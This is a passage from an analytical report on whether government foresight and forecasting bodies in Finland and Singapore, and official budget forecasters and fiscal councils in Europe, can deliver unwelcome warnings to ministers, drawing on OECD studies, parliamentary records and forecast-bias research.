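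Because each government chooses one theme per term, every other danger goes without a Report on the Future until the next government picks its subject. The Committee's own studies and the ministries' reviews cover some of these dangers, but neither obliges the cabinet to take a position.

The office printed Wilenius's assessment in full, including his statement that Finland was "simply lagging behind" in wind power. He also objected to the order in which the government had worked, but the office's milder foreword said only that the report "should have been more closely integrated" with the strategy. The foreword did not mention reactors, energy prices or wind power. A minister who read only the first page would have missed the harshest criticism, which appeared a few pages later. Nothing suggests that Wilenius suffered for his criticism. On this limited evidence, the most embedded of the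 Finnish bodies was willing to publish unwelcome criticism of its own work, at least from an outsider.

### The OECD's study

A decade later, in 2020 and 2021, the OECD assessed Finland's foresight system to find out why it so seldom affected decisions. OECD staff interviewed people, tested their findings in workshops, and ran four pilot studies with Finnish officials on adult learning, carbon neutrality, children's well-being, and cooperation between politicians and civil servants. The EU paid for the work, and officials from the finance ministry and the Prime Minister's Office coordinated it.

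The main finding of the OECD's *Anticipatory innovation governance* (2022) was that Finland produced good studies of the future but did not build them into strategy, budgets or experiments. The OECD has elsewhere described this gap between foresight and decisions as the "impact gap". Foresight work depended mainly on a "coalition of the willing" and went on alongside ordinary policymaking. The OECD also found that budget rules and legal procedures could discourage officials from considering alternatives, that ministries worked in silos, and that long-term reforms lost momentum when governments changed.

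Several of the OECD's recommendations would bring foresight closer to political decisions. The OECD wanted foresight to inform negotiations over the government programme, the agreement that sets a coalition's work for four years. It suggested that politicians and officials get to know each other at the start of each term, with help from a facilitator both sides trust. It also proposed a "right to challenge", under which a public body could apply for exemption from a rule or strategy if it could show a better way to get results. This would give dissent a formal procedure, which is rare in the cases covered so far. The OECD conceded that many of its recommendations were not new.

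The OECD looked for unused foresight and found plenty. It was less likely to find warnings that officials had softened or dropped, because its partners were the offices that run Finnish foresight. One of its recommendations was a "climate of psychological safety" to accompany a new role for middle managers. This suggests that some officials hesitate to voice doubts, though the OECD's summary gives no example.

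Little seems to have improved since. SGI's 2024 assessment ranked Finland second among the countries it covers for this kind of work, but described contact between the foresight unit and the ministries as "sporadic at best". It also found that government plans still tended to assume a single future. To save money, the government had cut a research programme in the Prime Minister's Office that supplied studies for the cabinet's agenda. In a 2020 study of Finnish foresight published in that programme's series, both policymakers and outsiders thought the link between foresight and policy was weak.

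### How the Committee gets its influence

Since the Committee for the Future has little power to make ministries act, political scientists have looked for less direct effects. For *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) interviewed 18 people between 2019 and 2021, including the Committee's members and staff and senior officials in Parliament and the Prime Minister's Office. They identified three ways the Committee could matter.

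The Committee brings more people into foresight. Outside groups find it an attractive partner because they can work with it without siding with the government or the opposition. Their contacts with it helped build a national foresight network, which the Prime Minister's Office later took over.

The government must also explain its view of the future publicly, because it has to send Parliament a report and then receives a public reply. In its reply to Juha Sipilä's government (2015–2019), the Committee asked for more input from the ministries.

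The Committee also involves the public more than ordinary Finnish committees, which guard their secrecy. In 2013 it collected citizens' views online for a law on off-road traffic. But few Finns know the Committee exists, so it probably adds little to public involvement.

Koskimaa and Raunio judge that the Committee's direct effect on policy has been "selective at best" and is hard to separate from that of the ministries. They did not formally code their interviews, and most of the interviewees ran the system they were describing, so the three mechanisms are best read as well-informed hypotheses.

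Interviewees also pointed to former members who had risen to high office. Jyrki Katainen, once the Committee's chair, and Sipilä, once a member, both became prime minister and continued with themes they had encountered on the Committee. The Committee can influence governments this way, but a former member who becomes prime minister will not necessarily protect independent research. Sipilä was in office during most of the 2015–16 shift towards politically steered research funding.

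The Committee's own working rules limit how blunt it can be. Its members try to work across party lines, like a scientific seminar, and their reports rarely make explicit political recommendations. This keeps every party willing to take part, but it also means the Committee seldom tells a minister that a policy is failing, even though it has little to fear from any of them. It criticised Brussels more openly when it passed on the complaint about politically chosen foresight themes, although the Finnish government chooses the theme of its own report in much the same way.

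The philosopher Simon Caney has proposed a stronger version of the Committee, which would examine every policy proposal before parliament. The opposition would also debate the government's vision on a set day each year. The Committee would then have to comment on decisions before ministers had taken them, when a warning is most useful but ministers least want to hear it. It would probably lose some of the cross-party goodwill that has kept it in existence.

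### Pressure on Sitra's money and mandate

Sitra has its own capital and its own law, so it should find it easiest to say unwelcome things, and it sometimes has. In 2018 it published a study arguing that Finland should cut emissions by 60% by 2030, well beyond the government's plans at the time. Finland adopted that figure in a new climate law in 2022, after other advisers had also recommended it. Much of Sitra's best-known foresight is safer because it deals with megatrends, which no minister is in charge of. In its 2023 list of megatrends, for example, Sitra warned plainly that the foundations of the economy were "cracking".

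Sitra gets nothing from the state budget, so no finance minister can cut its grant, but politicians can still try to take its capital. In 2019, Sitra transferred €100 million of its €776 million balance sheet to the state. Sitra's own board had proposed the transfer, according to Östman in the motion *Toimenpidealoite Sitran pääoman osittaisesta tulouttamisesta valtiolle*. In that motion, the Christian Democrats asked for €250 million more. The Social Democrats had earlier suggested taking €360 million. The board may have acted out of generosity or to head off a larger demand.

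In a later motion with the same title, Räsänen and other Christian Democrats asked why a single research institute needed so much public wealth. They argued that a smaller fund would have to rethink its work and return to its original purpose. These complaints concern size and focus, and nothing known about the dispute ties it to a particular Sitra finding. Peter Östman, who had wanted the extra €250 million, now sits on the supervisory board, according to Sitra's *Hallituksen toimintakertomus ja tilinpäätös 2025* (2026). So does Oras Tynkkynen, who wrote the mild foreword to Wilenius's assessment when he worked for the Prime Minister's Office. In a country of 5.6 million people, these bodies are closer together than the table above suggests.

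Sitra answers to Parliament, and politicians there have also tried to steer what it studies. In a debate in the Eduskunta (2025), a speaker reported that the economic committee wanted Sitra to take account of changes in the security environment. Sitra was also told to concentrate on essentials. The security request was reasonable, given that Russia, Finland's neighbour, is at war.

Sitra has been changing faster than any of these critics called for. In November 2025 it announced €50 million for public-sector productivity and said it would invest about €150 million in the growth of Finnish companies by 2030. A month earlier the government had proposed counting Sitra's research and development spending towards the state's own target from 2027, which would save the budget about €15 million. On 9 September 2026 Sitra (2026) announced an agreement with the finance ministry to work together on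 reforming public services.

The next day, Demokraatti's *Sitra aloittaa muutosneuvottelut* (2026) reported Sitra's third round of talks on staff cuts since 2024. The talks covered 83 of the 138 people in its domestic work, and Sitra aimed to cut the equivalent of 11 full-time posts despite a surplus of €50.7 million for 2025. It was moving resources from its own staff to grants and investments, and planned to have eight times as much funding to hand out in 2027 as in 2024.

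The law would even let Sitra give up foresight altogether. The Act on Sitra lists projects that explain alternative futures as one option, next to projects that make the economy more efficient or raise the standard of research and education. Sitra has not given up foresight, and in 2025 it started a new series of short foresight reviews on topical subjects. But it is also helping the finance ministry to reform public services, and will find it awkward to say in a published study that those reforms are going wrong. If Sitra is losing some of its independence, the cause is its partnership with the government, not threats.

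Parliament pays Sitra little attention. Sitra's 2025 annual report (Sitra, 2026) reached the chamber on the evening of 28 May 2026, and the debate ended within eight minutes. Two MPs spoke (Eduskunta, *Suomen itsenäisyyden juhlarahasto Sitran kertomus vuodelta 2025*, 2026). Mika Lintilä, who chairs the supervisory board, said that being a fund under Parliament gave Sitra firm backing. Vesa Kallio, from the same party, said he had stayed partly so that Lintilä would not have to address an empty room. He then recalled a Christmas parcel from Sitra containing nuts from Burkina Faso and chocolate from Peru, and hoped that Sitra's policy had changed since.

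### Consensus or design

Finland's record shows much neglect but very little silencing. Consensus politics might explain both. Finnish cabinets usually combine parties with quite different programmes, so most large parties share responsibility for past policy and expect to govern with their rivals again. This gives them less reason to punish a foresight body for embarrassing the other side, but it also gives the body good reason to avoid subjects that divide them.

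The comparison between the three bodies mostly suggests that candour does not increase with distance from ministers, although a simple theory of dependence predicts that it would. The Prime Minister's Office published Wilenius's criticism, the Committee avoids recommendations although no minister controls it, and Sitra mixes pointed studies with broad trends. All three are reluctant to take sides. Closeness to a pending decision seems to affect candour more than distance from ministers does. According to SGI, Finnish ministries write the impact assessments for their bills in a way that helps the bills to pass, and the assessments very rarely change a bill.

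Sweden is a problem for the consensus explanation, because it also has a reputation for consensus, yet one of Koskimaa and Raunio's interviewees said that new Swedish governments had usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects. Foresight there belonged to the executive, whereas in Finland MPs created the Committee and have kept it going. This is one person's remark, and the comparison is imperfect because Swedish parties have tended to govern in rival blocs. Still, the contrast suggests that parliamentary ownership helps explain why Finnish foresight has lasted, while consensus better explains its mild tone.

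Consensus also protects researchers less where the parties disagree. Forestry was one such subject for the Finnish environmental scientists who learned to keep quiet. Social policy may be another. In June 2026 Wille Rydman, the minister for social affairs and health, halved an €8 million budget for university research on social work. His officials had proposed 18 peer-reviewed projects and he removed nine, according to *Rydman poisti puolet tutkimusrahoista* (2026), an article in the Social Democratic paper Demokraatti. One of the nine was a study of the government's changes to child protection law. Another had links to research that a think tank close to his party, the Finns Party, had labelled poor.

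Rydman said he was saving money, and if half the budget had to be cut, some useful projects were bound to be cut too. The researchers worked in universities, outside the government, but a minister could still strike out their projects because he controlled that line of the budget.

His party wants to go further. On 22 October 2026 Rydman and the finance minister, Riikka Purra, who leads the Finns Party, presented €9 billion of savings and tax changes for the parliamentary term that follows the April 2027 election. The plan would abolish the environment ministry and several state agencies, according to Helsinki Times' *Finns Party targets immigrant benefits in €9 billion savings plan* (2026).

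## Singapore: foresight in the Prime Minister's Office

Singapore has kept the core of its foresight work among career officials in the Prime Minister's Office since 1995, whereas Finland divides its foresight among three bodies, two of which answer to Parliament. Singapore's planners are at least as deeply embedded in government as any unit in London, Brussels or Helsinki. Their work is harder to judge than that of most such units because outsiders can read very little of what they write.

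### From arms purchases to the budget

Singapore's foresight work began in the late 1980s in the defence ministry, which has to plan its purchases 10 to 15 years ahead. Peter Ho, then a deputy secretary there, wrote a paper suggesting that the ministry borrow scenario planning from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Scenario planners write several stories about how the world might develop, then test their plans against each one. Ho gives this account in the Public Service Division's *Conversations for the Future* (2011), the government's own history of its foresight. The government approved the method for general policy in 1993 and moved the planners to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995.

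Three shocks then weakened Ho's faith in scenarios: the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and SARS in 2003. He thought the planners had extended current trends too smoothly. Each national exercise also took about two years, and planners had little chance to update it during that time. In 2004 the government added the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme (RAHS), part of the national security staff in the Prime Minister's Office. Its analysts use software to search large amounts of text and data for weak signals and to map how events might affect one another. One inspiration was Total Information Awareness, an American defence project that aimed to find threats by linking databases.

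The Centre for Strategic Futures followed in 2009. It started in the Public Service Division, the part of the Prime Minister's Office that runs the civil service, and moved in 2015 to the office's new Strategy Group. The Centre sums up its work as "scout, challenge, grow": it looks for emerging issues and blind spots, questions the assumptions behind current policy, and teaches foresight to the rest of the public service. Teaching is the easiest of these tasks to show results for. According to the Centre's *Foresight 2017* (2017), the government had by then produced six sets of national scenarios and trained thousands of public servants.

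The government works its scenarios into the budget in stages. Every three to five years, a team from several agencies interviews ministers, permanent secretaries and some outsiders, studies the forces likely to shape the country, and writes a few scenarios. Since 1997 each ministry has had to review its strategy against them. Senior civil servants then lead teams on problems that involve several ministries, such as the position of middle-income workers. Each ministry receives a "block budget", a spending ceiling within which it sets its own priorities, and the planners work with the finance ministry to match strategy to funding. A separate list of strategic risks, begun in 2004, feeds into the same cycle.

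This is a much firmer link to spending than Britain or Finland has built, though the Public Service Division gives no example of spending that changed because of a scenario. The process also gives leaders several chances to shape a warning before it reaches them, because the planners interview them at the start and show them draft scenarios for comment.

Between national exercises, the Centre keeps a list of emerging issues. In the version it described in 2011, senior officials ranked each candidate by its likely effect on Singapore, its probability, and how much it would surprise public agencies. The third criterion is useful because it favours dangers for which nobody has prepared. But the voters were themselves public-sector leaders, and a high score could mean admitting that their own organisations were unready. The Centre said it also watched issues that lost the vote, in case they revealed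 a blind spot. Harjani (2019), one of the Centre's strategists, wrote in *Navigating Complexity and Uncertainty with Foresight-Infused Risk Management* that scanning needs such criteria but that they can make it less effective over time.

### The officials' case for closeness

Singapore's officials openly defend embedding, and their first argument is access. The Public Service Division wrote that the Centre's position put it "at the heart of government, with the ability to reach across agency stovepipes". In 2011 the head of the civil service chaired both the Centre's advisory board and a network of deputy secretaries that met every two months to discuss emerging issues. In *Integrating Foresight into Policy* (2013), Brockmann asked Lock Pin Chew, a naval officer who directed RAHS, what makes foresight work. Chew replied that "the key institutional parameter enabling foresight is top-level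 support".

Long careers are another advantage, because an official who raised a danger in 1997 could still be in a position to raise it again in 2017. Ho proposed scenario planning in the 1980s, later led the whole civil service, and then became the Centre's senior adviser. The official who wrote the foreword to *Foresight 2017* had worked on national scenarios since the first set, 20 years earlier. The European Commission's short-lived foresight units have had nobody comparable.

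The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, so elections have not interrupted the work either. The Centre's staff wrote in their 2011 history that democratic governments in many countries are "often paralysed" by problems whose consequences lie far in the future. Ministers who expect their own party to be in office when a problem arrives have more reason to want early warning of it.

The Centre also has an explicit duty to disagree. Its listed roles in 2011 included "challenge conformist thinking", and it was free to study matters that nobody considered urgent. In the Centre for Strategic Futures (2014) essay collection, its head, Kwa Chin Lum, described the futurist as sometimes a "devil's advocate". The second volume of the Centre's history, which covers the years after 2011, also includes challenging policymakers among its purposes.

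These conditions are close to the favourable case in Crawford and Sobel's model, where an adviser who shares the decision-maker's aims can reveal a great deal. Someone who has worked with a permanent secretary for 20 years probably knows how to deliver bad news so that the secretary will listen.

### A jester on the payroll

The same officials have explained, unusually frankly, why a planner might soften a warning. In the 2011 history, which the government published, they wrote that someone who describes a radically different future risks being "branded as subversive or lacking a sense of reality" and has "a real incentive to make his scenarios more palatable". They added that palatable scenarios give an organisation less reason to prepare for an uncomfortable future. This closely describes self-censorship, although they were writing about planners in general and admitted no particular case.

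Their answer came from Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, who said that the futurist should be a court jester, able to say ridiculous things and get away with it. But that works only as long as leaders tolerate it. Chew described a similar problem to Brockmann, saying that bosses give resources only to projects that convince them and that mainstream officials resist unconventional ideas, so those ideas need support from the very top. An idea that offends the leaders there has no other source of support.

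Kwa wrote that the job includes deciding when to raise an issue again, once it has gathered momentum. This is a good tactic, and most people who advise ministers probably use it. It also makes self-censorship harder to spot, because a planner waiting for the right moment looks the same as one who has given up.

Career concerns add to the pressure. In its first years, the Centre was part of the division that handled personnel and leadership development across the civil service. This made it easier to spread foresight training, but it also meant the Centre's staff worked for the organisation that managed civil servants' careers.

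Long one-party rule helps with continuity but makes some warnings more awkward. Finnish ministries' future reviews go to new coalitions, whereas an incoming government in Singapore has always belonged to the same party. Officials there who report a long-neglected problem are therefore also reporting that party's neglect.

### What outsiders can check

Most accounts of the Singaporean system come from people who work or have worked in it. Choo and Fergnani (2021), in *The adoption and institutionalization of governmental foresight practices in Singapore*, supplemented documents with 11 long interviews with senior figures. They traced the success of foresight to five factors. The most basic was a few "institutional entrepreneurs" who appealed to the country's sense of vulnerability. That message suited technocrats who wanted steady economic growth. They argue that it also helps explain why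 foresight remained underdeveloped in Singapore's companies and universities. The government has since put its AI safety institute in a university, however.

Choo and Fergnani studied why the practice became established, not whether planners spoke plainly. They call the case "classified" and say their interpretation needs checking against other evidence. Their interviewees were well placed to know how the system grew but also had reason to think well of it.

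The harshest outside assessment is *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning*, from the Risk Society and Policy Research Center at National Taiwan University. It reports that 80 officials from more than 30 agencies worked on the 2016 national scenarios, and that the government no longer publishes such scenarios. Outsiders could see only 18 cards describing the "driving forces" behind the 2016 scenarios. It also quotes Kenneth Paul Tan, a Singaporean political scientist, who wrote in 2016 that the exercises were still "limited to a technocratic elite" and that the public saw a few scenarios in "simplified and sterilized form".

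The Taiwanese review is convincing about secrecy but less so about results. It infers from low wages and high inequality that the planners neglected social problems. But the planners may have warned ministers clearly about both, and ministers may have decided to accept the low wages and inequality. Because outsiders can't see the scenarios, they can't tell whether the warnings were poor or ministers rejected them.

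Other research gives little help on this point. The Finnish futurist Tuomo Kuosa, whom the review also cites, reported that the finance ministry set up its own foresight unit to bring futures work into long-term budgeting. His account confirms that the unit exists but doesn't show what it changed. Djakonoff, Chua and Febriastati conclude that Singapore and Finland both struggle to build foresight fully into decisions. They wrote for a consultancy that was developing a course on this subject for a Singaporean university, so they had a commercial interest in the problem, though the Finnish evidence supports their conclusion.

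Several official claims about uptake therefore rest on the government's own evidence and have no outside check, though they may all be true. Officials say that scenarios influence how ministries spend their block budgets, and that the teams set up to follow the scenarios turned them into policy. In 2014 the head of the civil service, Peter Ong, also wrote that Our Singapore Conversation, a public consultation on the country's future, had led to "tangible shifts" in policymaking, but the Risk Society and Policy Research Center could find no clear account of which policies had come from it.

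Outsiders also have no legal means of getting the missing documents, because Singapore has no freedom of information law like the one used to obtain Britain's report on Exercise Alice. Officials who leak documents risk prosecution. In 1994 a court fined five people under the Official Secrets Act over the publication of an unreleased estimate of economic growth. One of them, a central bank economist named Tharman Shanmugaratnam, later became finance minister and is now President, but a junior planner could hardly count on their career surviving a conviction.

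### A terrorist attack, a hotel and an oil shortage

In a few cases, outsiders can compare what the planners said with what happened. Accounts of the first, the September 2001 terrorist attacks, are hard to reconcile. According to the Taiwanese review, when the attacks happened, officials were preparing the third set of national scenarios and trying to persuade colleagues that terrorism was a likely danger. But in his 2011 introduction, Ho listed the attacks among the shocks that scenario planning had not anticipated.

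Both accounts could be true if the planners worried about terrorism in general but expected nothing so large. In that case, an internal warning failed because colleagues did not believe it. But after a disaster, people often remember having worried about it. A scenario draft dated before the attacks, or a record of who objected to it, would settle the matter.

The second episode is better documented because the government briefly described its 1997 scenarios in public. In "Hotel Singapore", the country is rich and cosmopolitan, but few people feel attached to it and citizens behave like short-stay guests. In "A Home Divided", people identify with their own communities more than with the nation. The embedded planning unit chose these subjects because it had found that leaders were paying less attention to national identity than to the economy and foreign affairs, and it told them about this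 gap.

Between 2000 and 2010 Singapore's population grew by about a million, to 5.1 million, mostly through immigration. In 2014 Inderjit Singh, an MP from the governing party, told Parliament about a man of 30 who found the country "more and more like a 6 star hotel", perfect for those who could pay. The Risk Society and Policy Research Center concludes that the future feared in the scenario had arrived. One man's complaint can't establish that, and ministers may have judged that faster growth was worth some loss of attachment. Even so, the scenario is good evidence that the early planners could raise an uncomfortable subject, though the evidence that anyone changed course because of it is much weaker.

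In the third episode, Ong, the chairman of the Centre for Strategic Futures, admitted an error that another part of government had made before the Centre existed. In his foreword to the Centre's 2014 collection, he recalled his time as the top official in the trade and industry ministry around 2005. Officials there often discussed "peak oil", the idea that world production would soon reach its maximum and then decline, and they worried about falling supplies and unstable prices. By 2014 the conversation had turned to shale gas and cheap energy.

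The officials had been too alarmed, so this is not an example of keeping quiet about a danger. There is also no sign that anyone inside foresaw the shale boom and was ignored. Some outsiders disagreed with the peak-oil view at the time. The American energy analyst Daniel Yergin argued publicly in 2005 that oil supply would keep growing, though not because of shale. The view of 2014 did not last either. In 2021 and 2022, gas prices rose so steeply that several electricity retailers left the Singaporean market.

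Ong concluded that officials should prepare for several futures, and thought this mattered more than improving near- and medium-term assessments. That is reasonable advice for a small country that imports nearly all its fuel. But if the planners never give a probability and a date, nobody can later show whether their judgement was good or leaned towards what ministers wanted to hear.

### The dormitories

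On 8 February 2020 Singapore found the first Covid-19 case in its dormitories for migrant workers, which housed about 300,000 people. At the end of March several clusters appeared within a week. On 5 April the government sealed off two dormitories, and over the next three days the virus reached at least nine more. A national lockdown began on 7 April. By the end of the year nearly half the residents had caught the virus, many without symptoms, and two had died. These figures come from the Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023). An Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress (2020) noted that Singapore, though praised for its early response, had overlooked its migrant workers.

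On 23 March, about a week before the surge, the Straits Times printed a letter from a migrant workers' charity, which warned that a dormitory cluster was one possibility the country should prepare for. In the letter, reproduced in Transient Workers Count Too's *Employers' practices leave foreign workers vulnerable to infection* (2020), the charity pointed out that employers housed 12 to 20 men together and that there was probably too little spare accommodation to isolate people. When the clusters came, officials did have to look for other buildings.

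The letter to the country's main newspaper was plain and public, but it came late. A week might have been long enough to start testing samples of residents, but not to build new housing. In early April, the charity Transient Workers Count Too wrote that it "knew" the virus would reach the dormitories sooner or later. The crowding that made the virus so dangerous there was an older problem. In *Covid-19 spike among migrant workers* (2020), HOME, a second charity, said that it had repeatedly raised problems with dormitories before.

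Nobody outside the government knows whether an official gave a similar warning. In its chapter on the dormitories, the Prime Minister's Office says that charities provided meals and medical care, but mentions no warnings from them or anyone else. It explains that, without a clear picture of the health risks, the government was "unable to justify taking the drastic step" of restricting movement in and out of the dormitories, which suggests that somebody had at least considered doing so. The planners may have missed the danger, seen it and kept quiet, or reported it to superiors who wanted more proof.

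Closeness to ministers did little to reveal this danger, because the government itself knew so little. The dormitory operators held the housing records, and officials did not know which block a worker lived in, let alone which room. Some sick workers went to charities for treatment, so cases were not all recorded in one place. Volunteers who talked to the workers had some of the most useful knowledge.

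### A review by the founder

The Prime Minister's Office conceded in the White Paper that its early precautions in the dormitories "were insufficient" and that the outbreak could have become a major disaster. Officials should have investigated more deeply and used their scarce tests on samples of residents. The office also accepted that the government could have eased the workers' movement restrictions sooner, and that the long confinement had harmed their mental health. In the speech *On the COVID White Paper*, opposition MP Perera noted that the last of the restrictions ended only on 1 March 2023, a week before the White Paper came out.

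In their 2011 history, the planners wrote that SARS had "corrected our confirmation biases" and made the country more alert to pandemics. The most important admission for them came in 2023, when the government conceded that it had built its preparations on SARS and "had not adequately challenged certain assumptions". Because SARS had spread mainly in hospitals and ended within months, officials had concentrated on hospital outbreaks and kept most of their medical stockpiles in hospitals. When the first dormitory case appeared, they also followed procedures from 2003, and the prevailing view was still that people without symptoms could not pass on the virus.

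British planners made the same kind of mistake with influenza. It is more surprising in Singapore, because questioning assumptions was part of the Centre's job. The 2011 history had warned that governments sometimes learn the wrong lessons from a crisis, and gave the Asian financial crisis as an example. Singapore's planners understood the general point, but there is no public evidence that they applied it to SARS.

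The White Paper draws on an internal review by Ho, who interviewed ministers and civil servants. Few people knew the system better, but he had also proposed scenario planning, started the scanning programme and advised the Centre, so he was poorly placed to judge whether any of them had failed. The White Paper's chapters on the dormitories and on forward planning mention neither RAHS nor the Centre, so they don't show what either body had said about pandemics or whether anyone asked.

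The government's supporters praised the White Paper as frank, including the governing party's magazine, Petir, in *PAP Govt's Covid-19 White Paper is a frank, honest evaluation* (2023). The praise is partly justified, because the government admitted that it may have put too much weight on livelihoods when it was slow to close borders, and that its advice on masks had been too definite. Khalik (2023), in *Singapore flags errors, good calls and lessons*, counted eight things that the government said had gone well and six that could have gone better.

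It was easier to be frank because the overall record was good, with 1,711 deaths by December 2022 and a fatality rate among the lowest in the world. The government also kept control of the findings. In March 2023 Lawrence Wong, who had co-chaired the ministers' Covid-19 taskforce and is now Prime Minister, asked Parliament to endorse the White Paper. His motion, set out in *Opening Speech by DPM Lawrence Wong at the Debate on the Motion* (Wong, 2023), also affirmed the government's effort to learn from the pandemic. Unlike Heather Hallett in Britain, Ho had to rely on what his former colleagues chose to tell him, and the Prime Minister's Office wrote the published version.

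RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, credits the government with later efforts to improve migrant workers' housing, working conditions and healthcare. In April 2025 a new Communicable Diseases Agency, set up by law, took over work that the White Paper had said was scattered across several bodies.

The government also promised that in any future pandemic a separate team would think several steps ahead and ask "what if" questions, because officials running the daily response have no time to do so. This team would work during a crisis, so the promise does not imply a judgment of the Centre's long-range studies. The White Paper does not specify who would lead the team or whether it would have to listen to the charities.

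## Budget forecasts: a measurable test of independence

Budget forecasts can be scored for accuracy, unlike Singapore's scenarios and most of what foresight staff write in London, Brussels and Helsinki. Each year forecasters publish figures for economic growth and government borrowing over the next few years, and statisticians later publish what happened. Many of these forecasters work inside the finance ministry, for a minister whose plans look better if the figures are good. High forecast growth means high forecast tax revenue, so the minister can cut taxes or put off cutting spending without announcing a bigger deficit, and can blame bad luck if the revenue falls short.

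### Telling bias from error

Forecast bias is the average of forecast minus outcome over many forecasts. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an unbiased forecaster can still be wrong every year. In this invented example, a ministry and an independent body each forecast growth, in percent, for four years:

| Year | Actual growth | Ministry's forecast | Error | Independent forecast | Error |
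|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The ministry's forecasts were more accurate every year, but only they were biased, by half a percentage point. Honest errors should fall both above and below the actual figure over time, so a persistent lean in the direction the minister prefers is a better sign of pressure than the size of the errors.

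A consistent bias in growth forecasts takes a long time to detect. Suppose the random part of a forecast's error is typically 1.25 percentage points, which is about average for good forecasters. Averaged over *n* years, it shrinks to about 1.25/√*n*. By the usual statistical standard, a bias must be twice that size to be credible, so a bias of 0.5 points takes 25 years to detect. Researchers shorten the wait by pooling forecasts from several countries, but this helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because a recession tends to upset every country's forecasts in the same year.

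### Optimism in finance ministries

In *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, a 2004 European Commission working paper published as a journal article in 2006, Jonung and Larch tested the growth forecasts behind the budgets of four large countries from 1987 to 2004. One year ahead, the forecasts were too high by an average of 0.76 percentage points in Italy, 0.61 in Germany and 0.42 in France. The British Treasury's average error was almost zero, although it published its forecast several months earlier in the year than the others. Governments rarely cut spending when growth is lower than forecast, so the optimistic forecasts led to more borrowing. Jonung and Larch estimated that they added 0.2–0.3% of GDP (the value of everything an economy produces in a year) to the annual deficit in Germany and Italy.

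They also checked three countries where a separate institute made the forecast. The average errors were +0.30 points in Belgium, −0.18 in the Netherlands and −0.10 in Austria, none statistically distinguishable from zero. All three institutes were mostly government-funded, so public funding did not by itself produce detectable optimism. But Belgium's figure is not far below France's, and a test on so few years could easily miss a modest bias.

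In *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, a set of comments on Jonung and Larch's work, Martin (2013) found the evidence on growth persuasive and the link to deficits less so, and asked why the work covered only four countries. Jonung and Larch, who worked for the Commission, had suggested that governments might use the Commission's forecasts. Martin replied that they had overstated the Commission's advantage over governments, except in Germany's case.

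The sample grew with Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, which covers 33 countries, 26 of them European. Two years later Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, concentrated on 17 European countries with at least ten years of forecasts each. In both studies the optimism grew quickly with the forecasting horizon:

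| Average optimism | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 33 countries (Frankel), percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance, 33 countries (Frankel), % of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Budget balance, 17 European countries (Frankel and Schreger), % of GDP | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Frankel's explanation is that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The forecasts were also more optimistic in booms, which officials seemed to expect to last. When he tested for the same effect in slumps, he found it there too, apparently because officials expected a recovery.

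The over-optimism may have more innocent explanations. Many of the three-year forecasts in Frankel's sample date from the decade that ended in the financial crisis of 2008–09, which made nearly every forecaster look too optimistic. A budget figure can also be a target that ministers sincerely set and then miss. Private forecasters are a useful check because they faced the same crisis but had no budget to defend. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, which covers 31 countries, found that governments were generally more over-optimistic than private forecasters.

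The best evidence of motive comes from the euro area's rules. The Stability and Growth Pact caps a member's deficit at 3% of GDP, and a government that breaks the cap faces embarrassment and, in theory, sanctions. Frankel and Schreger found that before the financial crisis, a euro government forecast a deficit above 3% two years ahead only once, although actual deficits above 3% were fairly common. Among governments already over the limit, those in the euro made one-year forecasts that were 1.7% of GDP more optimistic than those outside it, and the gap was wider for two-year forecasts. General optimism can't easily explain why forecasts change at a legal limit.

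Pessimistic forecasts can also be useful to governments. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Finance ministries may also like low revenue forecasts because they make it easier to refuse other ministries' requests. An embedded forecaster may therefore lean towards pessimism if that suits its sponsor.

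### Do fiscal councils help?

A fiscal council is a non-partisan public body that scrutinises government budgets, often by producing or checking the forecasts behind them. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) counted 39 at the end of 2016. Two-thirds had started after 2007, many of them because of EU legislation. A 2011 directive and further rules in 2013 required independent bodies to monitor whether governments kept to their fiscal rules. The EU amended the directive in 2024. The European Commission's report *on the capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) describes 31 such bodies.

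The early evidence for councils looked strong. Frankel and Schreger found that, among euro countries over the 3% limit, those with an independent budget forecast made one-year-ahead forecasts that were less optimistic by 2.7% of GDP. But they warned that a country that cares about honest forecasts may be more likely to set up a council and less likely to distort its figures with or without one.

Beetsma and colleagues addressed part of this problem by comparing each of 27 EU countries before and after it had a council, while allowing for shocks common to all of them. Without those adjustments, budget forecasts were about 0.7% of GDP less optimistic where a council existed. With them, councils' effect on bias in growth forecasts was indistinguishable from zero in the main test, and their effect on bias in budget forecasts was weak. There was somewhat better evidence that councils made budget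 forecasts more accurate. They could not identify which features of a council, such as legal independence or protected funding, mattered.

Councils have more effect on budget forecasts than on economic forecasts, possibly because a government has more private information about its budget than about the economy. Many banks and institutes forecast growth, so a ministry whose forecast differs too much from theirs looks odd. Few outsiders can forecast a budget in the same detail.

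The largest and newest study, *Does oversight pay off* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), covers 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Countries created their councils in different years, which made it possible to separate the councils' effect from general trends. Errors in growth forecasts shrank within two years of a council's creation, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts shrank after four or five. The delay fits the idea that governments adjust once they learn that somebody will keep checking. The study provides better evidence of cause than earlier ones, but smaller errors do not necessarily mean less bias. Councils also tended to arrive with other reforms, such as new deficit rules, which makes the councils' own effect hard to isolate completely.

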